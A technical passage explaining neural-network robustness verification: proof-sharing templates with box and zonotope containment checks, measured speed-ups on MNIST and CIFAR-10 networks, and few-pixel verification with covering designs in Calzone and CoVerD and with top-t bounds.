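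For such verifiers, Fischer and colleagues propose running V_S on the whole network from the input region after a miss, V_S(I_i(x), N_{1:L}), instead of continuing from S. This restores the guarantee but repeats the first k layers for every miss. With DeepPoly, the verifier could also store the linear bounds of the earlier layers with S, so the backward pass can still reach the input.

By the theorem, precision cannot decrease, and it can strictly increase. For example, suppose layer k has a single neuron v, the next layer computes h = ReLU(v − 1) and passes v on unchanged, and the postcondition is h − 0.5v > −0.55. The postcondition holds for every v ≥ 0, since h − 0.5v is smallest at v = 1, where it equals −0.5.

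- On the template v ∈ [0, 2], the ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1], so DeepZ uses the slope 0.5 and gets h ≥ 0.5(v − 1). That gives h − 0.5v ≥ −0.5, and the proof succeeds.
- On the query v ∈ [0, 1.5], the input ranges over [−1, 0.5], the slope is 1/3, and h ≥ (v − 1)/3. Now h − 0.5v can only be bounded below by −0.583, and the proof fails.

Because the query lies inside the template, the containment check proves a query that DeepZ alone could not. This happens because DeepZ, unlike box arithmetic, can give a looser bound on a smaller region. Fischer and colleagues mention that precision could be gained more deliberately by proving the templates with a more precise V_T, but they leave this for future work and use templates only for speed.

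### Containment checks by shape

The check runs on every query, and an unsuccessful check adds runtime without saving any. The difficulty of the check depends much more on the template's shape than on the query's.

A box template is easy to check. If the query's state is also a box, the verifier compares the two boxes' lower bounds and their upper bounds for each neuron, which takes 400 comparisons for a layer of 200 neurons. The check passes only if every comparison succeeds.

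If the query's state is a zonotope, the check takes one more step. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) gives the general rule: if inequalities describe the outer body, it is enough to maximise each inequality's normal vector over the inner body, which takes polynomial time. A box over n neurons has 2n such inequalities, one for each lower and upper bound. For a zonotope a + Ae with every noise term in [−1, 1], the maximum has a closed form. Neuron i equals a_i + Σ_j A_ij e_j, and setting each e_j to +1 or −1 to match the sign of A_ij gives the largest value, a_i + d_i, where

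d_i = Σ_j |A_ij|.

The smallest value is a_i − d_i. The zonotope therefore lies inside the template with bounds [l_i, u_i] exactly when l_i ≤ a_i − d_i and a_i + d_i ≤ u_i for every neuron.

This amounts to enclosing the zonotope in its tightest box, with centre a and half-widths d, and comparing the two boxes. The check remains exact because a box contains a zonotope if and only if it contains the zonotope's tightest box. It also takes little arithmetic. With 200 neurons and 300 noise terms, computing d takes about 60,000 additions, while applying one 200 × 200 weight matrix to the same zonotope takes 12 million multiplications.

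In the small network, the half-widths for the ball of radius 0.2 are 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for h and 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 for g. The enclosing box is [0.6, 1.4] × [−0.2, 0.4]. The box includes negative values of g because DeepZ approximates the ReLU.

In principle, zonotope templates would be more attractive because they preserve the dependencies between neurons, which lets V_T prove larger templates. But a zonotope's compact description can represent a body with an enormous number of faces and corners. With 200 independent noise terms over 200 neurons, the zonotope is a skewed cube with 2²⁰⁰ corners, too many to test individually.

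Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another was already known to be coNP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exponent in the running time must also grow in proportion to the dimension, here the number of neurons in the layer. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard logical satisfiability problems are. It implies that no general method does substantially better than enumerating the corners.

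The hardness concerns arbitrary zonotopes, and a verifier could use an easier test that sometimes misses a true containment. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) develops sufficient conditions of this kind, which a linear program can check. For a query zonotope a + Ae and a template zonotope c + Gf, whose noise terms f also range over [−1, 1], one such condition is that there are a matrix Γ and a vector γ with

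A = GΓ, a − c = Gγ, and |γ_i| + Σ_j |Γ_ij| ≤ 1 for every row i.

Every query point a + Ae then equals c + G(γ + Γe), and the row condition keeps each entry of γ + Γe between −1 and 1, so the point lies in the template. But a template made from a ball around an MNIST image starts with 784 noise terms, one per pixel. If the query has 50 noise terms, the linear program has almost 40,000 unknowns. To save time, it would have to finish in much less than the roughly three milliseconds DeepZ takes for a whole patch query.

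If G is square and invertible, the template is a skewed cube with only 2n inequalities, and the verifier can multiply the query by G⁻¹ and compare the result with an ordinary box. But that multiplication takes about as much arithmetic as another affine layer, which removes much of the benefit of stopping early.

| Template | Query state | Containment check |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Box | Two comparisons per neuron |
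| Box | Zonotope | Sum the absolute coefficients, then two comparisons per neuron |
| Skewed cube | Zonotope | One matrix multiplication, then the box check |
| Polyhedron given by inequalities | Polyhedron given by inequalities | One linear program per template inequality |
| General zonotope | Zonotope | coNP-hard; a linear program can check a sufficient condition |

A verifier can use box templates and still propagate zonotopes. V_S can propagate a zonotope to layer k, check whether its enclosing box fits inside the template, and continue with the zonotope if it does not. V_T can treat the template's box as a zonotope with one noise term per neuron of layer k and propagate it through the remaining layers. Das and colleagues confirm that work on templates has used boxes for the stored states in practice.

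### Building a template

The generation procedure starts from a ball rather than from one of the queries. A ball lets every pixel vary a little, so its abstract state lets almost every neuron's value vary somewhat. The abstract state for one patch position would be wide for the few neurons that depend strongly on that patch and narrow for the rest, so the state for a patch elsewhere in the image would easily fall outside it.

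First, the procedure uses binary search to find the largest ε for which V_T can prove I_ε(x). Each step tries the middle of the remaining range and keeps the upper half if the proof succeeds or the lower half if it fails. Starting from [0, 1], eight steps narrow ε to within 1/256, about one grey level.

Next, it propagates the ball of that radius to layer k and encloses the resulting zonotope in a box with centre a and half-widths d. The proof for the ball does not apply to this box, because the box contains points outside the zonotope.

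Finally, a second binary search looks for the largest scale β at which V_T can prove the postcondition for the box with bounds a_i − βd_i and a_i + βd_i, and that box becomes the template. Each proof attempt covers only layers k+1 to L.

Scaling is what rescues the vertical segment. The template T has centre (1, 0.2) and half-widths (0.4, 0.2), so the scaled box is

[1 − 0.4β, 1 + 0.4β] × [0.2 − 0.2β, 0.2 + 0.2β].

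On this template, h − g is at least (1 − 0.4β) − (0.2 + 0.2β) = 0.8 − 0.6β, which is positive for every β below 4/3. With β = 1.25, the template becomes [0.5, 1.5] × [−0.05, 0.45], and h − g is still at least 0.05. The vertical segment's state, with h in [1, 1.5] and g = 0, now just fits inside. The negative values of g don't affect the proof, because no input produces them.

The radius of 0.2 kept the numbers simple, but a verifier can prove larger ones. With boxes, the ball's bound is 1 − 4ε, which allows any radius below 0.25. With DeepZ it is 1 − 3ε, which allows any radius below 1/3. If the search with DeepZ returns 0.3, the enclosing box is [0.4, 1.6] × [−0.3, 0.6]. On this box h − g can be as low as −0.2, so the box fails even though the ball passed. For the box to pass, the scale β has to shrink to just below 0.81. At β = 0.8 the template allows h only up to 1.48, so it again does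 not contain the vertical segment.

Starting from the smaller ball with DeepZ gives the box [0.6, 1.4] × [−0.2, 0.4], which tolerates any β below about 1.29 and matches the segment at β = 1.25. So the largest provable ball does not always give the best template. The procedure approximates the optimisation problem step by step and does not use the queries.

Binary search also relies on proofs that succeed on a larger region succeeding on a smaller one, which DeepZ does not guarantee. If they don't, the search may settle on a smaller ε or β than necessary. The template is still sound, because the procedure keeps only a scale at which the proof succeeded.

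#### Pixel masks

A ball over the whole image lets all 784 pixels change at once, which limits the provable ε. The procedure can instead build several templates, each from a ball in which only some of the pixels, the mask, may change. V_T can usually prove a larger ε when fewer pixels change, so each template can cover larger changes within its mask.

For example, four masks could cover the four quarters of an MNIST image, with 14 × 14 = 196 pixels each. Of the 729 positions for a 2×2 patch, 676 are then entirely within one quarter, and 53 cross a boundary. A patch that crosses a boundary may still match, because the containment check compares states at layer k, not pixels. The first-layer weight calculation shows a drawback of these masks. If a neuron has zero weight on every pixel in a template's mask, its value is fixed in that template's first-layer state, so a patch outside the mask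 that affects the neuron is likely to fail the containment check at that layer.

Das and colleagues report that earlier work found higher match rates with several masked balls than with a single full one, and used at most about four templates. Each additional template requires two more searches and another containment check for queries that have not matched yet.

#### Several layers

Templates can be placed at more than one layer. With templates at layers 2 and 3, for example, the verifier checks the query's state at layer 2 and stops if there is a match. Otherwise, it propagates the state to layer 3 and checks again. Matching earlier skips more layers, but some queries match only at a later layer.

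Soundness holds for each layer separately because the argument uses only the layers after the template. All the layers share one search for ε. The procedure can propagate the same ball through the network once, enclose its state in a box at each chosen layer, and repeat only the search for β. Das and colleagues took their baseline from this earlier work, a static policy that puts one template at each of layers 2 and 3.

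#### Rotated centres

For geometric queries, a ball around the original image may not contain the transformed image. Rotating an MNIST image by 2° moves a point 14 pixels from the centre by about half a pixel. At a sharp edge between ink and background, interpolation can then change a pixel by nearly half of its full range, well beyond the radii of 0.1 and 0.2 in the patch experiment. The rotated image looks almost the same, but it may fall far outside the ball at the edge and corner pixels where the ink ends.

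Fischer and colleagues therefore centre the balls on rotated copies of the image. With several templates, they can spread the centres over the range of angles so that each query, which covers a narrow slice of that range, has a template built from a nearby image. They still generate each template by searching for ε around the rotated copy, enclosing the layer-k state in a box, and searching for β. The postcondition is also unchanged, since every template must guarantee the class of the original image.

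## The cost of templates and the time they saved in 2022

Templates save time only if the work skipped on matching queries exceeds the work the templates add. Fischer and colleagues expressed this balance as a formula and measured it in 2022 on small, fully connected networks, where templates made verification 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast. Das and colleagues retested templates in 2026 on a wider range of networks and got more mixed results. The 2022 measurements are still the most detailed account of how the time is spent.

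### Adding up the time

Take r queries on one image and m templates at layer k of a network with L layers. The verifier builds the templates once, and only the queries that miss, a fraction 1 − ρ of the total, need the layers after k, so the total time is

t_build + r · (t_first + t_check + (1 − ρ) · t_rest).

To turn this into a speed-up, Fischer and colleagues assume that every layer takes the same time ν per query. The plain verifier then needs rLν for all the queries, and the parts of the sum become:

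- t_first = kν and t_rest = (L − k)ν.
- t_build = λmLν, where λ is the number of ordinary full-network proofs that would take as long as building one template.
- t_check = ηm, where η is the time to compare one query with one template.

Dividing the total by rLν gives the fraction of the plain verifier's time that is still needed:

λm/r + k/L + ηm/(Lν) + (1 − ρ)(L − k)/L.

Since k/L and (L − k)/L add up to 1, the speed-up is

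S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

Here S stands for the speed-up, not an abstract state, and λ is unrelated to the ReLU slope. In the 2022 paper's derivation, an intermediate line omits λ from the template-building term. The final formula includes λ but prints μ where ν should be.

The last term is the saving and the two before it are overhead. Das and colleagues rearrange the formula to get the lowest match rate at which templates pay off:

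ρ_min = (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k).

In a seven-layer network (L = 7), the factor L/(L − k) is 1.4 at layer k = 2 and 7 at layer k = 6. Offsetting the same overhead therefore takes five times as many matches at layer 6 as at layer 2.

### Why the settings conflict

If every query matched a template at layer k of an L-layer network and there were no overhead, the speed-up would be L/k. For seven layers, that is 7× at layer 1, 3.5× at layer 2 and 1.75× at layer 4. Templates should therefore go as early as possible, but the fewest queries match in early layers.

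The number of templates involves a similar conflict. More templates can only raise the match rate, but λm/r and ηm/(Lν) both grow with m. A large r helps with the first of these, because the verifier builds the templates once however many queries follow. It does nothing for the second, since every query needs its own checks. (ηm slightly overstates the checking time, because the algorithm stops at the first template that matches.)

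No known method can calculate ρ in advance. Fischer and colleagues point out that this would require reasoning about the network over all valid inputs, and it isn't clear which inputs are valid. They therefore found good settings by trial and error.

### The 2022 experiments

The tests used the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, Fischer and colleagues trained one network with seven layers of 200 neurons (7×200) and one with nine layers of 500 (9×500). The baseline and the template method both used DeepZ for verification. The timings are means of three runs on an Intel Core i9-9900K desktop processor.

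The networks were trained with interval training, which propagates boxes through the network and penalises it when the boxes are too wide to prove the right answer. The boxes were patch regions, covering all patch positions for every MNIST image and ten random positions for each CIFAR-10 image. This training probably favours templates, since a network trained to keep patch boxes narrow should produce patch states that fit inside a template more easily.

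The MNIST networks classified 98.3% (7×200) and 95.3% (9×500) of ordinary images correctly. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48.8% and 48.1% correctly.

### Patches: what was achievable and what was achieved

On the 7×200 MNIST network, Fischer and colleagues placed one template at a single layer and varied which layer. They also timed each part of the method separately, which shows how fast it would have been if every query had matched.

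| Template layer | Match rate | Perfect matching, equal layer times | Perfect matching, measured layer times | Same, with building and checking | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 7.00× | 4.57× | 3.75× | 1.08× |
| 2 | 85.6% | 3.50× | 2.90× | 2.51× | 1.83× |
| 3 | 94.1% | 2.33× | 2.13× | 1.92× | 1.72× |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.75× | 1.69× | 1.56× | 1.49× |

The third column is L/k, and the other columns come from the experiment. Layer 2 is the best single choice. It has a lower match rate than layer 3, but each match skips five layers instead of four.

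At layer 2, the formula without overhead gives a speedup of 1/(1 − 0.856 · 5/7), or 2.57×. The measured speedup was 1.83×, and the timings account for most of the difference.

The plain verifier took 2.10 seconds per image. The first two layers took about 0.72 seconds, or 34% of that, compared with 29% if all layers took equal time. The first layer was slower than the others, probably because it has 784 input pixels while they have 200 input neurons. Building the template added about 0.06 seconds, which corresponds to a λ of about 20. Checking all 729 queries added about 0.05 seconds, or 0.07 milliseconds per query. With these overheads, templates at layer 2 would break even if about 7.5% of queries matched.

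The 14.4% of queries that missed then had to go through the other five layers, which should have taken about 0.20 seconds. These parts add up to 1.03 seconds, but the measured time was 1.15 seconds. One likely reason is that queries that miss tend to have wider abstract states and more unstable neurons than average. DeepZ adds a noise term for many of these neurons, so each layer takes longer.

At layers 3 and 4, the speed-up is close to what perfect matching would give, and Fischer and colleagues conclude that their template generation is near-optimal there even though it solves the optimisation problem only approximately. That conclusion is fair, but it also means better templates could add little speed at those layers. Layers 1 and 2 have more room for improvement. At layer 1, perfect matching would have given a 3.75× speed-up, but the actual templates gave 1.08×.

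Using templates at both layers 2 and 3 reduced the time slightly further, to 1.09 seconds. About 8.5% of the queries match no template at layer 2 but match one at layer 3, and each of those still skips four layers. Adding templates at layer 4 as well raised the time to 1.14 seconds.

### Four templates were slower than none

Fischer and colleagues then kept templates at layers 2 and 3 and varied the pixel masks. One setting used a single ball over the whole image, another used two masks (the central 6×6 pixels and everything else), and the third split the image into quarters.

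| Templates per layer | Match rate | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DeepZ) | – | 2.14 |
| 1, whole image | 94.1% | 1.11 |
| 2, centre and border | 94.6% | 1.41 |
| 4, quarters | 95.0% | 3.49 |

One template nearly halved the time. Four templates matched more queries, as intended, and took 63% longer than not sharing at all.

Using four templates instead of one raised the match rate by 0.9 percentage points, which is six or seven of the 729 queries. The plain verifier needs about three milliseconds per query, so the extra matches saved at most 20 milliseconds, while the extra templates added 2.4 seconds.

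That is also far more than the formula predicts. If building a template took 0.06 seconds, as it did for a full ball at layer 2, three more would add about 0.2 seconds, plus perhaps 0.3 for the extra checks. But the second template added 0.30 seconds, and the next two together added 2.08. So λ is not really constant, and a masked ball seems to need much more work than a full one. This may be because the search reaches a larger ε on fewer pixels, which makes more neurons unstable, but that is a guess, because the timings for the masks don't separate building from checking.

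### Larger networks and CIFAR-10

With one template at each of layers 2 and 3, the four networks compare as follows.

| Dataset | Network | Patch queries verified | Patch queries matched | Plain (s) | Templates (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7×200 | 97.0% | 94.1% | 2.10 | 1.10 | 1.91× |
| MNIST | 9×500 | 95.3% | 93.0% | 2.70 | 1.32 | 2.05× |
| CIFAR-10 | 7×200 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 3.28 | 2.45 | 1.34× |
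| CIFAR-10 | 9×500 | 46.2% | 34.2% | 5.48 | 4.48 | 1.22× |

Small differences between baselines, such as 2.10 and 2.14 seconds for the same MNIST network, come from separate timing runs. With 3×3 patches instead of 2×2, the speed-ups stayed around 1.6× for MNIST and 1.3× for CIFAR-10.

Fischer and colleagues expect templates to become more useful as verifiable networks get larger. The formula supports this if queries still match at layer 2 or 3 as L grows. The evidence in the table is mixed, since the deeper network gained more on MNIST but less on CIFAR-10.

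The CIFAR-10 match rate was only about 34%, but much of the shortfall has little to do with templates. DeepZ could prove only 42.2% of the patch queries on the smaller network, and queries that fail will rarely match a template. The networks also misclassify more than half the images. If a misclassified image counts as a failure on every patch, as in the usual definition of verified accuracy, the match rate could hardly exceed one half. Of the queries that can be proved, about 80% matched a template on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 97% on the smaller MNIST one.

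On CIFAR-10, a template at layer 1 matched only 0.1% of the queries, about one per image, so by the formula the method should have been slightly slower than plain DeepZ. Instead it took 9% less time (2.98 seconds against 3.27). So few matches cannot explain the speedup, so either the two programs differ in some other way or the timings are noisier than they look. The best CIFAR-10 result, 2.32 seconds with a template at layer 3 only, is 1.41 times as fast as the baseline but only 1.28 times as fast as the run with the nearly useless layer-1 template. I trust the 1.28 figure more as an estimate of what sharing contributed.

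The CIFAR-10 averages also call for caution because the algorithm runs every patch query before combining the verdicts. Someone who only wants to know whether an image is verified could stop at the first failed patch, and on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, 71% of images have at least one. For those images, stopping early could save more time than templates do.

### Rotation, contrast and brightness

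The geometric tests used the 7×200 MNIST network and one template per layer. They covered the small changes in rotation, contrast and brightness described earlier, with each of the three ranges split into r parts.

| r | Queries | Queries verified | Queries matched | Plain (s) | Templates (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 87.3% | 73.1% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 1.64× |
| 6 | 216 | 94.8% | 91.0% | 9.29 | 3.81 | 2.44× |
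| 8 | 512 | 95.9% | 94.2% | 20.64 | 7.48 | 2.76× |
| 10 | 1,000 | 96.5% | 94.9% | 38.50 | 13.38 | 2.88× |

Finer splitting helps because smaller pieces have smaller abstract states, which fit inside the template more often, and because it spreads the time for building the template over more queries.

These four rows are also a decent test of the formula. If we assume that all matches happen at layer 2, fitting the two overheads to the rows for r = 4 and r = 10 gives a λ of about 7 and a checking time of about 2% of a query. With those values, the formula gives 2.49× at r = 6 and 2.78× at r = 8. The measured figures were 2.44× and 2.76×, a close fit for such a simple model.

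The λ of 7 is well below the 20 for patches because λ measures the template relative to an ordinary query, and geometric queries take longer than patch queries. A patch query on MNIST starts with four noise terms, so it propagates quickly, while the ball behind the template starts with 784. A geometric query changes pixels all over the image, so propagating it takes about as long as propagating the ball. If the times in the table are per image, as they are for patches, a geometric query took 38 to 48 milliseconds and a patch query about three.

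Users could put the time saved into finer splitting. With templates, r = 8 took 7.48 seconds and verified 93% of the images, compared with 9.29 seconds and 91% for r = 6 without templates.

A harder test covered rotations of up to 40° in either direction, split into 200 slices of 0.4° each. DeepZ proved 82.1% of the slices but only 15% of the images.

| Templates | Slices matched | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
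| None | – | 11.79 |
| 1 | 38.0% | 9.15 |
| 2 | 41.1% | 9.21 |
| 3 | 58.5% | 8.34 |

Using several templates helped here, unlike with patches, because one ball cannot reach images rotated by 30°, but two templates were no better than one. The centres are the midpoints of equal parts of the range, so one template sits at 0°, two at −20° and 20°, and three at about −27°, 0° and 27°. Two templates therefore leave out the upright image, where the network is presumably most confident and the provable ball is largest. That would explain why the third template, which restores the upright image, added 17 percentage points when the second had added three. The overall gain was still only 1.41×.

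### Were the queries solved one at a time?

Modern verifiers often process many queries in one batch, which spreads the fixed time of each software call across them. Comparing any other improvement with a baseline that does not batch can make the improvement look larger than it would be in practice.

Fischer and colleagues write their algorithm as a loop that takes one region at a time, and they give no batch size. Judging by the MNIST timings, the runs seem to have worked this way too. The plain verifier took 0.41 milliseconds per query and layer on both the 7×200 and 9×500 networks, even though a 500×500 weight matrix has more than six times as many entries as a 200×200 one. If arithmetic took most of the time, the wider network should have been much slower per layer. Fixed overhead for each call, repeated for every query, would explain the equal times. On CIFAR-10 the wider network was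 about 30% slower per layer, which is still far from a factor of six. I think the baseline more likely ran without batches, though these timings don't prove it.

If both programs verify queries one at a time, the speed-ups compare them fairly but may not carry over to a batched verifier. Suppose a verifier sends all 729 patch queries through the network together. If 5% of them match no template, it still has to make every call for the remaining layers, only with fewer queries in each. Removing 95% of the queries therefore saves little when calls take most of the time, though the formula should still roughly hold when arithmetic does. The geometric queries have many more noise terms and each took more than ten times as long as a patch query, so their speed-ups are more likely to survive batching. The same caution applies to graphics processors, which rely on large batches for their speed.

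### Why convolutional layers delay matching

All the networks in these experiments were fully connected, so every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. Fischer and colleagues explain why templates depend on this full connectivity.

A query can match a box template only if the template has some width at every neuron where the query has width. Writing supp for the set of neurons whose interval has non-zero width, the requirement is

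supp(query) ⊆ supp(template).

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the template's intervals must also be wide enough and in the right place. A template built from changes to one part of an image can meet the condition for a patch elsewhere only if the layers in between spread those changes over many neurons. A single fully connected layer can do this, because each of its neurons combines all the pixels.

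Each neuron in a convolutional layer reads a small window of the previous layer, often 3×3. A change in the top-left corner of the image therefore affects only neurons near the same corner of the next layer, and it takes many layers to reach the other side.

A ball over the whole image avoids the support problem because it gives nearly every neuron some width, but that width can be too small. In a fully connected first layer, the four patched pixels usually account for far less of a neuron's weight than the fraction ε that the ball allows. In a 3×3 window that contains the whole 2×2 patch, they account for about 4/9, or 44%, if the weights are roughly even, which is far more than a ball with ε = 0.1 can cover.

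Stacking convolutional layers widens the window gradually. The patch makes up 16% of the 5×5 window of two 3×3 layers and 8% of the 7×7 window of three. These percentages are only a rough guide, because weights are uneven and there are ReLUs between the layers, but they may help explain why queries don't match until layers that pool information from a whole region or the whole image. By then, few layers remain to skip. In a seven-layer network where queries start to match only at layer 5, the speed-up cannot exceed 1.4× even if every query matches.

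Recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time, have the same difficulty. Fischer and colleagues suggest that other ways of building templates might avoid it, but they did not test any in the 2022 paper.

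## Few-pixel robustness through larger shared regions

Sharing proofs at the input avoids the difficulty with convolutional layers, because whether one input region lies inside another does not depend on the network. Patch and rotation regions rarely nest, so this kind of reuse helps little with them. It is much more useful when the verifier can construct the larger regions itself, as it can when an attacker may change a few pixels anywhere in the image.

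Such an attacker picks any t pixels of an image x and gives them any values. With v pixels and values between 0 and 1, the attacker can reach the set

B_t(x) = {z ∈ [0, 1]^v : z differs from x in at most t pixels},

which the literature calls an ℓ0-ball, because the ℓ0 "norm" of a vector counts its non-zero entries. A colour pixel counts once, although changing it changes three numbers.

A 2×2 patch has only 729 possible positions on an MNIST image, but there are 15,621,558,876 ways to choose any four pixels and 80,007,984 ways to choose three. Plain DeepZ needed three milliseconds for a patch query. At that speed, checking each pixel set separately would take almost three days per image for t = 3 changed pixels, about a year and a half for t = 4, and more than two centuries for t = 5.

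### Covering small sets with large ones

For a set S of pixels, let R(S) be the box in which the pixels in S range over [0, 1] and all others keep their values from the input x. If T is a subset of S, then R(T) lies inside R(S), so a proof of robustness on R(S) also proves robustness on R(T). One proof for 50 free pixels therefore covers all 19,600 triples among them.

The verifier then needs a family of larger pixel sets, chosen so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. Such a family is called a covering design. For example, with seven pixels and t = 2, the seven sets {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7} and {3,5,6} contain each of the 21 pairs exactly once, so the verifier needs seven proofs instead of 21.

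Dividing the number of triples in the image by the number in one set gives a lower bound on the number of proofs. For t = 3 on a 784-pixel image:

| Pixels per set | Triples per set | Proofs needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 80,007,984 |
| 10 | 120 | 666,734 |
| 25 | 2,300 | 34,787 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 4,083 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 495 |
| 200 | 1,313,400 | 61 |

Real coverings need somewhat more sets, because sets that fit together perfectly rarely exist. For 50-pixel sets, a finer count raises the minimum to 4,265. For any two pixels, the sets containing both must together include each of the other 782 pixels. Each set has room for 48 of them, so at least 17 sets contain the pair. By the same reasoning, each pixel is in at least 272 sets, so the covering needs at least 784 × 272 / 50 sets, which rounds up to 4,265.

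Larger sets are harder to verify, though. When S has 50 pixels, R(S) includes images in which all 50 have changed, which a three-pixel attacker cannot produce. The proof can therefore fail even when every triple inside S is safe, so after a failure the verifier has to try smaller sets.

### Calzone

*Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) introduces Calzone, a complete verifier built on this idea. Calzone analyzes each box with GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, and plans its coverings using measurements on the image being verified.

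First it draws random pixel sets of many sizes and runs GPUPoly on them. This gives, for each size k, an estimated success rate p(k) and an average time τ(k). Dynamic programming, which solves the smallest cases first and reuses their answers, then finds the best way to continue after a failure at each size. If n(k, k′) is the number of k′-pixel sets needed to cover a k-pixel set, the expected time for a set of size k is, in outline,

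T(k) = τ(k) + (1 − p(k)) · min over k′ < k of n(k, k′) · T(k′).

The recursion starts at k = t, where Calzone responds to a failure by calling a complete solver instead of trying smaller sets. Once T(k) is known for every size, Calzone can choose the set size for the first covering of the whole image in the same way.

Subsets of a failed pixel set can pass less often than random sets of the same size. Suppose that random 50-pixel sets pass 80% of the time and random 25-pixel sets 95% of the time, and that every subset of a proved set would also pass. A 25-pixel subset of a failed 50-pixel set then passes only 75% of the time, because 0.95 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75. Planning with the 95% rate would therefore predict a 5% failure rate after a refinement, when the actual rate is 25%.

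Once it has a plan, Calzone goes through the sets in the first covering. It discards each set that GPUPoly proves safe and covers each failed set with smaller ones of the planned size, repeating as needed. When a set of exactly t pixels fails, Calzone passes it to a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which represents each unstable neuron's phase by a variable that is 0 or 1. The solver either proves the set safe or returns an actual attack, which makes the method complete. Each of these regions is much easier for the solver than the full ball because only t pixels are free.

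Calzone handled t up to 5, typically taking a few minutes per image and a few hours on the hardest instances. A baseline that gave the whole problem to a MILP solver failed to scale at t = 3.

The boxes in a covering are also ordinary queries with the same postcondition, so a verifier can add templates. Das and colleagues did this and reported an average gain of 1.13× over earlier template reuse.

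### Choosing a covering without building it

Calzone's plan relies on all sets in a covering having the same size. Some of the coverings with the fewest sets come from finite geometry and exist only for particular numbers of points, which usually don't include 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) presents CoVerD, a verifier that can use these coverings because it allows sets of different sizes.

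The seven sets in the earlier example are the lines of the smallest such geometry, where any two points lie on exactly one line. Deleting pixel 7 from every set leaves {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6}, {2,4,6}, {2,5}, {3,4} and {3,5,6}, which still contain every pair of the remaining six pixels. For an image, the verifier starts from a geometry with more points than the image has pixels, assigns the pixels to randomly chosen points and deletes the other points. The result is called a covering verification design.

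For t = 3 the sets are planes in a three-dimensional geometry, because any three points lie on a common plane. Such a geometry exists for every q that is a prime or a power of a prime. It has q³ + q² + q + 1 points and the same number of planes, and each plane contains q² + q + 1 points. With q = 16 there are 4,369 planes, which contain about 49 pixels each after the geometry is restricted to 784 points, one per pixel. With q = 9 there are 820 planes with about 87 pixels each. Both families cover all 80 million triples of pixels.

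Which one is faster depends on how often the proofs fail. A failed 87-pixel set can be refined with 14 sets of at most 44 pixels. The pixels are split into eight groups of at most 11, and a classical design gives 14 combinations of four groups such that any three groups appear together in one of them. If all the smaller sets pass and every check takes the same time, the 820 large sets are faster as long as fewer than about 31% of them fail. Comparing many candidates like this would be useful, but building them all would take a lot of time and memory.

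CoVerD avoids this with a theorem about the sizes of the cut-down sets. Say the original geometry has v′ points and k′ points in each set, and v of the points become pixels. Every point lies in the same number of sets, so the sets keep a fraction v/v′ of their points on average, and the mean size is

m = v·k′/v′.

Every pair of points also lies in the same number of sets. Counting the surviving pairs in the same way gives the variance,

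m · (1 + (v − 1)(k′ − 1)/(v′ − 1) − m).

For the six-pixel example, the formulas give a mean set size of 18/7 and a variance of 12/49, which match the four sets of size 3 and three of size 2. Neither depends on which points the verifier deletes. The standard deviation is about 6 pixels for q = 16 and about 2 for q = 9.

CoVerD uses these two values to predict how many sets of each size a candidate will have. It combines the prediction with success rates and times for each size, and picks the candidate with the lowest expected time. It constructs only that candidate, while the analysis runs. Storing the full design before deletion would be impractical for larger t. At t = 5, the corresponding geometry with q = 16 has 1,118,481 sets of 69,905 points, or about 78 billion entries, before the deletion reduces each set to roughly 49 pixels.

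This is possible because each set in the geometry consists of the points that satisfy one linear equation over a number system with q elements. A program can therefore list the pixels that satisfy an equation, submit that set to GPUPoly and then discard it. Several graphics processors can work on different equations at once.

CoVerD was on average 1.3 times as fast as Calzone at t = 3, 2.8 times at t = 4 and 5.1 times at t = 5, so the better coverings matter more as the number of pixel sets grows. One t = 4 run described in detail in the paper took 23.49 minutes. The tests used one fully connected and seven convolutional classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Most have between 1,000 and 5,000 neurons, and the largest has almost 35,000.

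### A bound for t changes among k pixels

Calzone and CoVerD both prove more than necessary because their boxes let every pixel in a set change at once. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes most of this excess by changing one step of the bound computation.

DeepPoly's backward pass ends with a linear function of the input pixels, Σ w_i z_i, which the verifier minimizes over the region. For each pixel i, let d_i be the lowest value that w_i(z_i − x_i) can take. d_i is never positive, because leaving the pixel unchanged gives zero. Over a box, the minimum is the value at x plus the sum of all the d_i. If the attacker may change only t pixels, the sum includes only the t *lowest* d_i. Earlier work had used this "top-t" rule for single-channel inputs in [0, 1], and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extend it to any input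 ranges and to colour images.

In the paper's example, a neuron computes 2z₁ − 3z₂ + 7z₃, where each input lies in [−1, 1] and at most t = 2 inputs may change from their original values (−0.3, 0, 0.65). The neuron's original value is 3.95, and changing z₁, z₂ or z₃ alone can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55 respectively. The box bound subtracts all three decreases and gets −12, while the top-t bound subtracts only the two largest and gets −10.6. Such differences accumulate through the network. The output's lower bound is −1 with the box and 0.05 with top-t, so only top-t proves that the output is non-negative.

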